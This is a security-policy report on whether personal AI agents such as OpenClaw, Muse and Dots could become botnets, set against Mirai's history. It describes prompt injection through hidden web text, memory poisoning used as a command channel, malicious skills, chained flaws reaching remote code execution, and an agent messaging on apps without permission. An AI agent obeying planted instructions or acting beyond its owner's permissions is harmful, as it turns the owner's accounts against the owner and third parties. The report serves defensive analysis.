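# Could personal AI agents be turned into botnets? What the record of IoT security law suggests

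## What are botnets and personal AI agents, and how could one be built from the other?

A botnet is a set of machines or accounts, called bots, that one attacker controls remotely without their owners' consent. Owners often don't notice, because the machine keeps working normally while the attacker's software runs in the background. The attacker sends orders over a command-and-control channel. In the simplest design, every bot connects at intervals to a server that the attacker runs and downloads instructions. Because the police or an internet provider can shut down that server, some attackers have the bots relay orders to one another instead.

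A personal agent is an AI system that acts for one consumer through that person's accounts or computer. It might answer email, book a train or dispute a phone bill. Like a bot, it stays online, takes orders over the internet and acts without anyone watching. It differs from a bot in who gives the orders, so the question is how hard it would be for an attacker to take the owner's place in many agents at once.

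### Why attackers want many machines

One reason is the amount of traffic that many machines can send together. In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, they flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. A single home connection sending 10 megabits per second is harmless, but 100,000 of them together send a terabit per second, which would overwhelm most websites. Mirai, the malware that took over cameras and routers in 2016, became known for DDoS attacks.

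Using many machines also makes an attack harder to detect. A website will block an address that makes 50,000 login attempts, but if 50,000 household connections make one attempt each, the site cannot easily tell them from its customers. Attackers can also steal the passwords and payment details that many captured machines hold, and use the machines' processors to mine cryptocurrency while the owners pay for the electricity.

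Agents would change this mix. A hijacked camera gives an attacker little more than a network connection, while a hijacked agent may provide a mailbox, a browser already signed in to shops, and a language model that the owner pays to run. A botnet of agents would probably earn more from fraud and theft than from flooding websites, and it might look little like Mirai to outside observers.

### How an agent turns text into action

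OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to the user's messaging apps, files and browser. It is a good case to study because its code is public. It appeared in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and became OpenClaw later that month. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the program's parts one by one.

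Suppose the owner sends a Telegram message asking the agent to find last month's electricity bill and save it in the tax folder. An adapter for Telegram checks that the sender is on a list of approved people and passes the message to the gateway, which connects the agent's parts. The agent runtime then combines standing instructions, earlier conversation and the new message into one long text and sends it to a language model. This can be a commercial model such as Claude or GPT on another company's servers, or one that the owner runs at home. The model returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names an action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The runtime carries out the action, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model to get the next step. The loop continues until the model returns an answer for the owner.

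Commands that touch the owner's computer go to a separate process on that machine, which checks each one against a list of permitted commands. If the owner has set up a sandbox (a sealed-off area for running programs), the command runs inside it. Otherwise it runs directly on the computer, with access to all the files there.

Owners can extend the agent with skills, which are add-ons, often written by third parties, that give it new instructions or tools. In OpenClaw, a skill includes a file of instructions that the runtime loads into the model's input at the start of a session and treats as trusted.

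In ordinary software, the code determines what happens, so an attacker who cannot change the code has to find a mistake in it. In an agent, the model's output is "itself a control signal", as Suwansathit and colleagues put it, so anyone who can influence the text the model receives has some influence over the computer, the mailbox and anything else the agent can operate.

### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them. In a harmless example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's author has added a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI that summarises the page to finish with a joke about penguins. Human visitors can't see the line, but the agent reads it and ends its summary with the joke.

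The recipe, the hidden line and the user's request all reached the model as text, and the model treated the hidden line, which a stranger had written, as part of its task. The stranger didn't have to break into anything. The same mechanism could have done real damage if the hidden line had asked for a copy of the user's latest bank email and the agent had access to the mailbox. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern with hidden text that tells the agent to disclose what it knows about its current task. Emails, documents and the output of other tools can carry such text, as web pages can.

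Injecting one instruction into an agent might produce a single theft, but a botnet also requires that the attacker be able to send new orders later. OpenClaw keeps the owner's preferences and other lasting information from one session to the next, and Wang and colleagues warn that text planted in this memory can shape later tasks long after the original page has gone. If a planted instruction sent the agent back to a certain web page every morning for new tasks, it would amount to a command-and-control channel.

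Developers train their models to resist injection, but they do not rely on that training alone. When Meta launched its Muse agent, Tarek Sheasha, an engineer and vice-president at the company, wrote that any such agent "will sometimes be attacked via the data it reads". His post, *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (2026), describes a system whose designers assumed that the agent might be under attack at any time and tried to limit the damage. Meta also offers outside researchers up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user.

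### Who runs the agent, and how many there are

OpenClaw is a self-hosted agent, which the user installs and runs on a computer or a rented server. Muse and OpenAI's Dots are vendor-hosted agents, which run on their provider's servers. The owner of a self-hosted agent decides whether strangers on the internet can reach it, how strong its password is and when to install updates, while the provider of a vendor-hosted agent makes nearly all of these choices for every user. The provider can fix a flaw in every copy at once, but a flaw it misses may also be in every copy.

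Meta gives each Muse user a virtual machine, a software imitation of a separate computer, in its cloud. According to Sheasha, the part of Muse that handles untrusted material runs in an isolated cell inside that machine and never receives the user's real credentials. Everything it exchanges with the outside world passes through a checkpoint that the agent cannot override. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a broadly similar design, in which each dot has its own computer and works across the apps that the user connects. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on what the user allows. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that they can also sign in to websites through ChatGPT's password manager.

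Muse has the clearest user figures. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on an earnings call that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent by 21 October 2026, six weeks after its launch, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports internal data from some weeks after the launch, which showed that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week and just over 4 million used it in some way. The number of agents set up may be more relevant to an attacker than the number in active use, since an agent that its owner has forgotten can still have accounts connected to it, and nobody is looking at what it does.

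OpenAI has not given a comparable number for Dots, but it has widened access quickly. Until 2 December 2026, consumers needed a $100-a-month plan. The $20 plan is now enough, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that Dots had also become available in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Dots are switched on by default for businesses on the ChatGPT Enterprise plan, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

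Nobody has a full count of OpenClaw installations, because the copies run on their owners' machines. The usual substitute is the project's number of stars, or bookmarks, on GitHub, the site where it publishes its code. Wang and colleagues gave a figure of more than 330,000, and by October 2026 the total had passed 390,000, according to ClawBeat's *Why Everyone Stopped Talking About OpenClaw?* (2026), a short digest of a blog post. OpenClaw is the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history, according to a post on GitHub's own blog (Cochran 2026, *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*). Many people star a project without running it, and others run it without starring it, so these totals reflect interest but are a poor measure of installations. Self-hosted users are probably far fewer than Muse's, but the uncertainty is wide. They may also be getting less expert,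 since OpenClaw 2.0, released on 30 August, began as an effort to make installation simpler (Rudolph 2026, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*).

### Three routes that the phrase "AI botnet" can cover

An attacker can take over the computer on which an agent runs. Ordinary malware gets in through a weak password, an infected download or a flaw in a program, possibly the agent itself. The most serious flaws allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. The computer then joins the botnet much as a camera joined Mirai, and the attacker also gets the agent, its memory and its saved tokens (digital keys that let software use an account without the owner's password).

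An attacker can also take over the agent without infecting the computer. The agent program still runs as its developers intended, but it follows someone else's instructions, which might arrive through prompt injection, a malicious skill or a stolen token. This is harder to detect because antivirus software looks for foreign programs, and there may be none. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the harmful step takes the form of a legitimate tool call, so the runtime has no way to distinguish it from one the owner wanted.

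Finally, an attacker can build a botnet by using AI agents to search for flaws, write malware and break into other people's routers or servers. The resulting botnet may contain no AI. The attacker doesn't need a consumer's agent for this, so safer settings on personal agents would do little to prevent it. This report is therefore mainly about cases where an attacker captures the computer or the agent. Attacks by agents matter here chiefly because people cite them as evidence that personal agents have already joined botnets.

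An attacker who starts by misleading the agent can end up controlling the whole computer. Suwansathit and colleagues found that an attacker can combine three separate OpenClaw flaws, each rated moderate or high, to get from a single tool call to remote code execution on the owner's machine without logging in. Malware on the computer can also rewrite the files from which the agent takes its instructions, and so take control of the agent.

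### Exposed, vulnerable and compromised

Reports about agent security often give one large number, which may count exposed, vulnerable or compromised instances. An exposed instance is a running copy of an agent that anyone on the internet can reach. Researchers can count these from outside by contacting internet addresses in bulk and noting which ones answer the way the agent does. A vulnerable instance has a flaw that an attacker could use. Whether an instance has such a flaw depends on its version and settings. A compromised instance is one that an attacker controls. To count these, someone has to look inside the machine or detect it doing the attacker's work.

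None of these counts can substitute for another. ClawBeat refers to "over 135,000 publicly exposed instances vulnerable to remote code execution", but a scan that only records which addresses respond would also count exposed copies whose owners had installed the fix for that flaw. An agent can also be vulnerable even if no stranger can connect to it directly. Wang and colleagues cite a finding by the company Oasis Security that a malicious web page could hijack an OpenClaw agent on the user's own machine during ordinary browsing, without any plugin. In that case, the user's browser connects to the agent.

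Vendor-hosted agents can be vulnerable too. *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that an outside researcher told Meta in September 2026 of a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's Muse virtual machine. Two months later, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a chain of flaws that could let one malicious web page expose a user's private chats. Both findings concern what an attacker could have done, so they are evidence of vulnerability rather than of an actual attack.

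The size of a botnet depends on the compromise rate, the share of a population of devices or agents that attackers control at a given time. If attackers controlled 1% of 10 million Muse agents, they would have 100,000 bots. Attackers could control many of the 135,000 exposed copies of OpenClaw or none, because the number of exposed copies doesn't measure how many are compromised.

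## How did Mirai take over hundreds of thousands of devices?

Mirai spread by logging in to devices with the default passwords their manufacturers had set. It targeted IoT (internet of things) devices, which are everyday products that connect to the internet. Most of its targets were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) tracked it from August 2016 to February 2017 using internet scans, decoy devices, records from the companies it attacked and more than 1,000 samples of the malware.

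### The infection cycle

A Mirai bot began by sending short probes to random internet addresses to see whether they answered on Telnet, a service that lets someone type commands into a distant machine. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes Telnet as outdated, but many cheap devices still left it open to anyone.

When a device answered, the bot tried to log in with ten username and password pairs picked at random from its built-in list of 62. If one worked, the bot sent the device's address and the working login to a report server. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, checked what kind of system the device ran and installed a matching version of the malware. The new bot hid its traces, closed the services through which a rival attacker could get in, and waited for commands from the command-and-control server. Meanwhile it probed for more devices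 to infect.

On each visit to a device, Mirai tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62. If exactly one pair opens the device and the ten guesses are all different, a single visit succeeds with probability 10/62, or about 16%. But Mirai visited devices repeatedly, and the chance of a break-in rises to about 51% after four visits (1 − (52/62)⁴) and about 90% after thirteen.

Antonakakis and colleagues monitored 4.7 million addresses that no device was using, where most incoming traffic comes from scanning. They could identify Mirai's probes because each one carried the target's own address in a field that normally holds a random number. In seven months they counted 116.2 billion probes, which works out at roughly one every 12 minutes for each address. Later versions of Mirai also probed for other weaknesses, so not all of these probes would have led to password guesses, but a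 device whose password was on Mirai's list would probably have been infected within hours.

Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so restarting the device removed it. But the factory password still worked afterwards, and Telnet was open again. KrebsOnSecurity (2016), the security journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that such devices could be reinfected within minutes. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), tested this in a laboratory with seven vulnerable devices. Restarting removed Mirai from all seven, but six were reinfected once back online, after an average of just under two minutes for a router and 47 minutes for the slowest storage drive.

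The seventh device, a camera, stayed clean for 48 hours even though its factory password still worked, because it blocked all logins for 30 minutes after one wrong guess. Reinfection was much rarer in real homes than in the laboratory. Of 97 customers of one internet provider, only five showed signs of Mirai again in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues could not explain the difference.

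### How fast Mirai grew, and why it stopped

The botnet appeared on 1 August 2016, shortly after a two-hour preliminary scan from a single address at a hosting company. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated its size by counting the devices that were actively scanning at the start of each hour. They didn't add up addresses because providers often give a household a new one. Over the seven months, they saw Mirai probes from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the largest number of devices infected at once.

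| Time | Infected devices |
|---|---|
| First minute | 834 |
| First 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| Late November 2016 (peak) | 600,000 |
| Late February 2017 | about 100,000 |

Mirai's estimated doubling time early on was 76 minutes. At that rate, a botnet of 1,000 devices would double 7.9 times in ten hours and reach about 240,000.

That pace could not last, since another ten hours of it would bring the total to more than 57 million. Growth slowed within the first day. The count rose from 11,000 devices after ten minutes to 64,500 after 20 hours, which is fewer than three doublings, at an average of nearly eight hours each. Mirai also spread more slowly than some earlier worms (malware that spreads by itself from machine to machine). Code Red had doubled every 37 minutes and Blaster every nine minutes. The paper suggests that Mirai's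 devices were too weak to scan quickly, that most guesses failed, or that the loader could not keep up.

Mirai was also running out of targets. Suppose that 300,000 devices worldwide have open Telnet and a password on Mirai's list. When Mirai has infected 3,000 of them, 99% of the probes that reach such a device find it uninfected. When it has infected 150,000, only half do, so each bot infects new devices at half its early rate. At 270,000, the rate falls to a tenth. A larger botnet also loses more bots to reboots every day. Growth stops when reboots and clean-ups remove bots as fast as the remaining ones can infect new devices.

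Some internet providers increased those losses. According to KrebsOnSecurity, Mirai's author, posting as "Anna-senpai", claimed that the botnet had shrunk from 380,000 devices to about 300,000 as providers reacted to the attack on that site. An attacker's claim is weak evidence, but the measurements support it. Between September and February, the number of bots on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had held more than any other, fell by 98.5%. A drop that steep suggests that the company intervened.

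The November peak came from a software flaw in the system that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. Some versions of Mirai began to exploit it on 26 November. The flaw let attackers run code on routers remotely without a password, which gave them new devices to infect. *Mirai and Its Heirs* (2026), a review by the internet-scanning company Censys, says that the attack cut off more than 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers. Deutsche Telekom soon sent its routers a fix, and the number of infections fell.

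### The attacks of 2016

Attacks on OVH, a French hosting company, began on 18 September. According to SC Magazine, OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, said the botnet consisted of 145,607 cameras and video recorders and the largest single attack reached 799 gigabits per second. Two simultaneous attacks peaked at a combined 990 gigabits per second on 20 September, according to HotHardware's *Latest IoT DDoS Attack Dwarfs Krebs Takedown At Nearly 1Tbps*. If every device took part equally, each sent about 7 megabits per second, roughly as much as one high-definition video stream. The botnet and attack sizes are OVH's own figures. Antonakakis and colleagues attributed the attack to the original Mirai botnet, but they had no traffic records from OVH to check.

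The evidence that Mirai carried out the attack on Krebs's site is better. The researchers compared a sample of 12,847 attacking addresses with those they had seen scanning, and 96.4% matched. On 21 September the site received 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the attacks on it since 2012.

A month later, on 21 October, attackers flooded Dyn with traffic. Dyn helped to run the system that translates website names into the numerical addresses of their servers. Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter became hard to reach, though nobody had attacked their servers. These companies may not have been the intended victims, because the attack commands concentrated on addresses connected with Sony's PlayStation network, and the same attackers also targeted other gaming services.

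Dyn at first spoke of "tens of millions" of addresses but later put the number of attacking devices at up to 100,000, according to The Register's *How many Internet of S**t devices knocked out Dyn?* (2016). Ordinary computers had inflated the first count by repeating requests that went unanswered. Dyn could not confirm the often-quoted peak of 1.2 terabits per second, according to Tripwire. Only 71% of the attacking addresses matched known Mirai scanners, so other machines may have taken part.

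### The source code and its authors

Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on an internet forum on 30 September, so by the time of the Dyn attack anyone could run a Mirai botnet. Krebs thought the motive was self-protection, so that Mirai's creators would not be the only people with a copy if the police came with a search warrant.

Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 separate groups of command-and-control servers, and traced the attack on Dyn to a different group from the one that had attacked Krebs. The new operators added passwords and ways to break in, but they were largely competing for the same devices. A security executive quoted in IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war, enslave Chinese firm's surveillance cameras* called it a "turf war". Each version of the malware blocked rivals from the devices it infected, and Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 control-server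 addresses.

The total number of infected devices exceeded its September level only during the November peak, so in the short run, publishing the code seems to have added more attackers than bots. The long-term effects were greater. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* attributes much of the later spread of IoT botnets to the public code, and Aisuru and Kimwolf, which were used in record-breaking attacks in late 2025, descend from Mirai.

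Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, who wrote Mirai, were 20 or 21 when they pleaded guilty to computer crimes in December 2017, according to FCW's *Mirai botnet perpetrators plead guilty* (2017). Jha and White ran a company that sold DDoS protection to operators of Minecraft servers. According to Censys, they attacked those servers to create demand for the service, brought in Norman to help with the botnet, and rented out attack time to others. The three later agreed to help the FBI with botnet investigations in exchange for lighter sentences. FCW's report links them to an attack that cut off large parts of the internet, apparently the one on Dyn, but Censys attributes the Dyn attack to an unidentified user of the published code.

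### Seven conditions that made it possible

The password guessing was crude and would have failed against most laptops of the time. It succeeded because of how manufacturers built these devices and how people used them.

1. Strangers could reach the devices by default. Telnet was open when the product left the factory, and many owners did not know that it existed. A home router usually blocks connections from outside, but as Censys explains, a feature called UPnP lets devices open a path through it without any action by the owner. Reachability alone did not decide who got infected, though. Before Mirai, China had 22.5% of the world's devices with open Telnet, and it later had only 6.5% of the infections. Colombia had 1.7% of the devices and 14% of the infections.

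2. Many units shared one login. A manufacturer that gave every camera of a model the same password made it possible for one entry on Mirai's list to open all of them. Some owners could not fix this even if they tried. Zach Wikholm of the security company Flashpoint told KrebsOnSecurity that certain devices had a second password built into their internal software. Owners could change the password on the settings page, but the built-in one went on working through Telnet.

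3. There was no working update channel. Many manufacturers had no practical way to repair a device after selling it. Deutsche Telekom could update its routers automatically, which is why it recovered quickly in November 2016. But the flaw that let Mirai in was in the same remote-management system, so an update channel can itself be a way in if its security is poor.

4. A few manufacturers stood behind many devices. Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik made the largest numbers of infected devices that Antonakakis and colleagues could identify. They could identify only about a third of the scan records, so the ranking is rough. Still, one careless decision at a large manufacturer could put the same weakness into a very large number of homes.

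5. The devices were always on. Few people switch off a router or a security camera at night, so malware that disappeared at every reboot could survive for days. In the networks that Çetin and colleagues studied, half of the infections among business customers lasted longer than 198 hours, against 66 hours in a group of households. The authors suspect that businesses restart their equipment less often.

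6. Owners noticed nothing. An infected camera went on filming. Most bots scanned at an estimated rate of less than 250 bytes per second, far too little to slow down a home connection, although an attack could use much more. Even if researchers spotted an infected device, they usually had no way to find out who owned it or to contact that person.

7. The costs fell on third parties. Neither the companies that made the devices nor the people who owned them had to pay for most of the damage.

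Attackers could do without shared passwords (condition 2) more easily than the other conditions. The November attack did not need them, and Antonakakis and colleagues warned that giving each device a random password would be only a first step, because attackers would move on to software flaws. Aisuru has since exploited such flaws. Any method of attack works for longer when devices are not updated, and on more devices when there are few manufacturers. Conditions 3 and 4 therefore probably matter more in the long run than shared passwords.

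### Why neither maker nor owner had to pay

A camera's manufacturer earns its money when it sells the camera. Safer defaults and years of updates cost extra, and shoppers cannot see which companies have paid for them. A hijacked camera still films, so its owner still gets what they wanted from it. The harm falls on the website that the camera helps attack, which has no contract with the owner or the manufacturer. *Large-Scale (Semi-)Automated Security Assessment of Consumer IoT Devices* (Schöttle, Janetschek and colleagues, 2025) quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier: "neither the buyer nor the seller cares". The paper compares insecure devices to invisible pollution, an example of what economists call a negative externality, a harm that a transaction does to people who took no part in it.

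Akamai, a company that carries and protects web traffic, had been defending Krebs's site for free. It stopped during the September attack because the traffic had become too expensive to handle, according to HotHardware's *It Could Get Ugly, Source Code For 'Mirai' IoT DDoS Botnet Released*. Google then took over the defence. Both companies spent money on the attack, while the manufacturers kept what they had saved on security.

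The argument has limits. Krebs expected that some owners would complain about slow connections, and buyers who care about security may be willing to pay for it. Schöttle and colleagues cite research suggesting that this willingness is growing, but it can help only if buyers can tell a secure product from an insecure one. Deutsche Telekom is also an exception. When Mirai cut off its customers, the company had both a strong reason to fix the routers and a means of doing so, and it acted quickly. Most camera manufacturers had neither. A baseline-security law sets minimum security requirements for every product of a class. The main economic case for such a law is that it makes manufacturers pay for precautions that mostly protect other people.

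Owners of personal agents would have more reason to care than camera owners, because their mail and money would be at stake, and providers would have more to lose. But an attacker who steals from the owners also alerts them. Someone who wanted to keep a botnet of agents for months would do better to leave the owners alone and use their agents against other people, so most of the harm would again fall on outsiders.

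## Are personal agents deployed with insecure defaults?

The devices Mirai targeted shipped with Telnet open to anyone on the internet. OpenClaw's default settings normally allow connections only from programs on the owner's own computer, and those programs need a token that OpenClaw generates during set-up. The defaults for what the agent may do are much looser. Unless the owner changes them, the agent can run commands on that computer without asking.

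| OpenClaw setting | Default in January 2026 | Default in later 2026 documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | Programs on the same computer | The same, except in containers |
| Authentication | Token generated at set-up; owners could switch it off until 30 January | Token generated at set-up; owners can switch it off for local use |
| Approval before commands run | None while the sandbox is off | None unless the owner adds it |
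| Sandbox | Off | Optional |

### Who can connect

OpenClaw's gateway accepts connections on port 18789, a numbered entry point on the computer. It can listen at 127.0.0.1, the "loopback" address, which only programs on the same machine can reach, or at 0.0.0.0, which makes it listen on every network the machine is connected to.

Published accounts disagree about which of these is the default. According to OpenClaw's *Network exposure*, as it stood in October 2026, the gateway uses loopback on an ordinary computer and 0.0.0.0 when it detects that it is running in a container, a sealed package in which many server operators run their software. Even then, the gateway is reachable from the internet only if someone routes outside traffic to the container.

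The project's own pages have also been inconsistent. In September, OpenClaw's *Configuration — gateway* listed loopback as the default even inside a container, and said users of Docker, a popular container program, had to change it so that anyone outside could connect. Yet a May release by OpenClaw (2026) had already extended a separate container default to machines rented from the hosting company Fly. People testing on a laptop and on a rented machine could therefore have correctly reported different defaults.

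OpenClaw's *Web (Gateway)* (2026), dated 11 January, already advised owners who wanted remote access to leave the gateway on loopback and reach it through Tailscale, a service that joins a person's own devices into a private network. The gateway required authentication at any address other than loopback, and the set-up wizard generated a token even for local use.

Owners could still switch authentication off until OpenClaw (2026) removed that option in a release on 30 January. By September a no-authentication mode was back, but the set-up wizard does not offer it, and if other machines can reach the gateway's address, the gateway will not start without authentication.

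The next release, a day later, fixed a bug that could set the token to the word "undefined". Every affected copy would have had the same password, like many of the cameras that Mirai captured. The release notes do not give the number affected. The gateway now rejects that word as a password, along with blank entries and the sample passwords in its documentation.

Strangers can also reach an agent through a messaging app. OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) locked incoming direct messages by default on every messaging service, and the project urged users to update as soon as possible. No scan of internet ports would detect that an agent accepts messages from anyone.

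### What the agent may do without asking

OpenClaw's *Exec tool* (2026), dated 24 January, describes two protections. Commands went to a sandbox by default, and a command sent to the owner's computer needed the owner's approval unless it was on a list of permitted commands. Two days later, OpenClaw (2026) added a warning that the sandbox was off by default. With the sandbox off, commands addressed to it ran directly on the computer that hosted the gateway and did not need approval. An owner who had read only the earlier version could easily have believed that both protections were working.

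By May the documentation was more open about this. OpenClaw called running commands without approval "YOLO mode" and described it as the default unless the owner tightened the settings. The project then introduced an intermediate "auto" mode, which OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* explains. In this mode, commands on the permitted list run immediately, and a language model reviews the others. The model can allow a single low-risk command, and uncertain cases go to a human.

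The post describes the no-prompt mode as too blunt to be the only good answer for everyday use, but says "We are not changing the default today" because auto mode was still being tested and operators should remain free to choose. In August, OpenClaw still listed full access as the default for owners who had set up neither restrictions nor a sandbox. By late November, OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommended auto for coding agents, but owners still had to turn it on.

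According to OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*, an agent with full access can also make lasting changes to OpenClaw's configuration, including installing plugins, without a human approving each one. The agent cannot approve an increase in its own permissions. A plugin or changed setting may be more useful to an attacker than a single command because it can persist.

These settings matter even if no stranger can connect to the gateway, because prompt injections arrive in web pages and emails that the agent itself fetches. A loopback address does not stop them, though approval or a sandbox might. It also did not protect against the token-theft flaw CVE-2026-25253.

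OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes the sandbox, which is off by default, as an imperfect boundary that still limits the damage a misled model can do. Leaving it off has a real benefit, because an agent needs access to the owner's files to do things like put an electricity bill in the tax folder. But many people who accept this default have never weighed that convenience against the risk.

### How owners undo the safe network default

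An assistant that answers only on the computer where it runs is of limited use when its owner is away. In *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, a study for the security company Bitsight, Cruz followed the steps owners take to get around this. Many rent a cheap server, install OpenClaw there and set it to listen on all networks. Online influencers recommended this arrangement, some while warning viewers that the agent could control everything on the machine.

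In early 2026, an owner who did this got an error on the first visit from outside. The connection was unencrypted, so the browser would not create the digital identity that OpenClaw used to recognise approved devices. The error message listed Tailscale or an encrypted connection as fixes, but it also listed a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that removed the error by turning off the device check. The owner then needed only a password, and OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a" when Cruz tried it.

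The sample configuration in the current documentation locks out an address for five minutes after ten failed logins within a minute. An attacker with one address would need just over ten minutes to try all 26 one-letter passwords, because the tenth and twentieth guesses would each trigger a lockout. An attacker with three addresses would not have to wait, and a botnet has thousands. None of these attackers could guess a long random token. OpenClaw's security check warns about passwords shorter than 24 characters, but only owners who run the check will see the warning.

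Other owners used a reverse proxy, a program that receives requests from the internet and passes them to another program, often on the same machine. Requests from anywhere then appeared to OpenClaw to come from the owner's own computer. Cruz warned that this could give anyone full access to a copy of OpenClaw without a login.

The project tightened its treatment of such connections on 30 January, but the same mistaken trust also affected OpenClaw's connection to BlueBubbles, an iMessage relay. When OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, outsiders could bypass the connection's password and inject fake messages, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026). By October, the gateway was rejecting logins through any proxy on the same machine unless the owner had explicitly configured that proxy.

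Owners can also be wrong about what their firewall blocks. Many Linux users block unwanted connections with a tool called UFW. Docker sends its containers' traffic through separate rules, so an owner can block a port in UFW and still leave it open. OpenClaw's documentation now explains how to fix this.

Hosting guides also influence how securely agents are deployed. A guide from E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for AI agents, tells users to make the gateway listen on all networks because E2B's service cannot reach it otherwise. The guide keeps the token, which makes this setup much safer than a proxy that removes the login. OpenClaw made remote copies safer by abolishing the no-authentication mode, but the same release also encouraged more of them by adding instructions for five cloud hosts.

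They have since removed one cause of the bad advice. Device approval now works over unencrypted connections, so owners no longer need to disable it to get past the browser error. Another setting that bypassed the device check no longer has any effect. These changes probably help more than another warning would, since Cruz found that people clicked through the existing warnings, but they don't fix copies that were installed from an old guide and never updated.

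### How many copies are exposed

Bitsight's regular scans found almost 1,000 copies of OpenClaw online between 1 and 27 January 2026. Bitsight then began scanning the whole internet every day for copies that answered on port 18789 under any of the project's three names. The daily count rose by 177% between 27 and 28 January, and by 8 February Cruz had recorded more than 30,000 distinct copies.

Censys counted about 21,000 on 31 January, and SecurityScorecard, another security company, reported over 135,000 in February. Later figures reached 500,000. Part of the increase is probably real, because OpenClaw was spreading quickly, but the counts also measure different things.

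Censys's figure is for one date, while Bitsight's adds up 13 days. Suppose 10,000 copies are online at any time, and new copies replace 2,000 of them each day. A one-day scan finds 10,000 copies, while 13 daily scans find 10,000 + (12 × 2,000), or 34,000 distinct copies. Cruz points out that people trying out OpenClaw often started and deleted copies. Counting internet addresses can inflate a total further, as it would have done with Mirai.

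The count also depends on which ports are scanned. A scan of port 18789 alone misses copies behind a proxy that receives visitors on an ordinary web port, and these probably included some of the copies without any login. A broader scan finds more copies but is also more likely to count other programs as OpenClaw. Some of the apparent copies may be decoys that researchers set up to watch attackers. A figure of 500,000 is hard to use unless its publisher explains how it handled these problems.

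None of these totals is a count of vulnerable copies. Cruz's probe established that a copy was there and answered. Testing whether a stranger could take it over would often mean trying a password, which is generally illegal on someone else's machine. Cruz did have indirect evidence from the copies' names, because versions called Clawdbot or Moltbot could run with no authentication. The number of Moltbot copies kept rising after the name changed to OpenClaw. But an old copy may well have a password, even though its owner could have removed it.

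Cruz quotes someone who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's port and saw the first probes within minutes. Some attackers tried prompt injection. The more skilled ones ignored the language model, connected directly to the gateway and tried to bypass its login or make it use an older, unpatched protocol. These attempts show that attackers were interested, but not how many real installations were compromised.

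The counts with firm dates come from January and February. They cover the first rush of users and predate most of the later safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how many copies were exposed in December. For a rough comparison, Mirai had infected 64,500 devices after 20 hours. If all of Bitsight's 30,000 copies had been online and open to attack at once, they would have made a botnet less than half that size. Each bot might have been more useful to an attacker, though, because many of these copies were on rented servers, which usually have faster connections than a home camera.

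### What users report

Users' complaints give some idea of what happens inside an installation, which scans cannot show. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) draws on more than 25,000 posts from 13 OpenClaw-related forums on Reddit, written between January and July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 posts that might concern security, and human reviewers kept 162. The researchers added 180 security reports from the project's GitHub page and matched each problem to a standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

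| Type of weakness | Number | Share of 521 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection | 87 | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution | 61 | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected secrets | 35 | 6.7% |
| Network | 22 | 4.2% |
| Uncontrolled use of resources | 18 | 3.5% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 3.5% |

The access group includes reports of outsiders getting in through exposed gateways or weak logins, and reports of the agent doing more than its owner wanted. One user who had connected OpenClaw to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The 35.3% therefore covers more than problems caused by exposed ports. This mix is consistent with the default settings, where loose permissions are at least as much of a problem as exposed ports.

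Akhond and colleagues counted these weaknesses as reported and did not test whether anyone could exploit them. A single post could be counted more than once, and 329 of the 521 weaknesses came from the 162 Reddit posts. People who post about security are unlikely to be typical users, so the study cannot show what proportion of installations are unsafe.

The researchers also found 543 suggestions in the replies for making OpenClaw safer. The most common, at 27%, was to restrict what the agent can access, for example by giving it a separate GitHub token that can only propose code changes. Another 17% recommended isolating it from the rest of the computer. Experienced users were telling others to add protections that the default installation leaves out.

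### Vendor-hosted agents

Muse and Dots don't open a port in the user's home, so a scan like Bitsight's would not find them. The defaults that matter for them are which accounts they can use, which actions need the user's confirmation and what they do without being asked.

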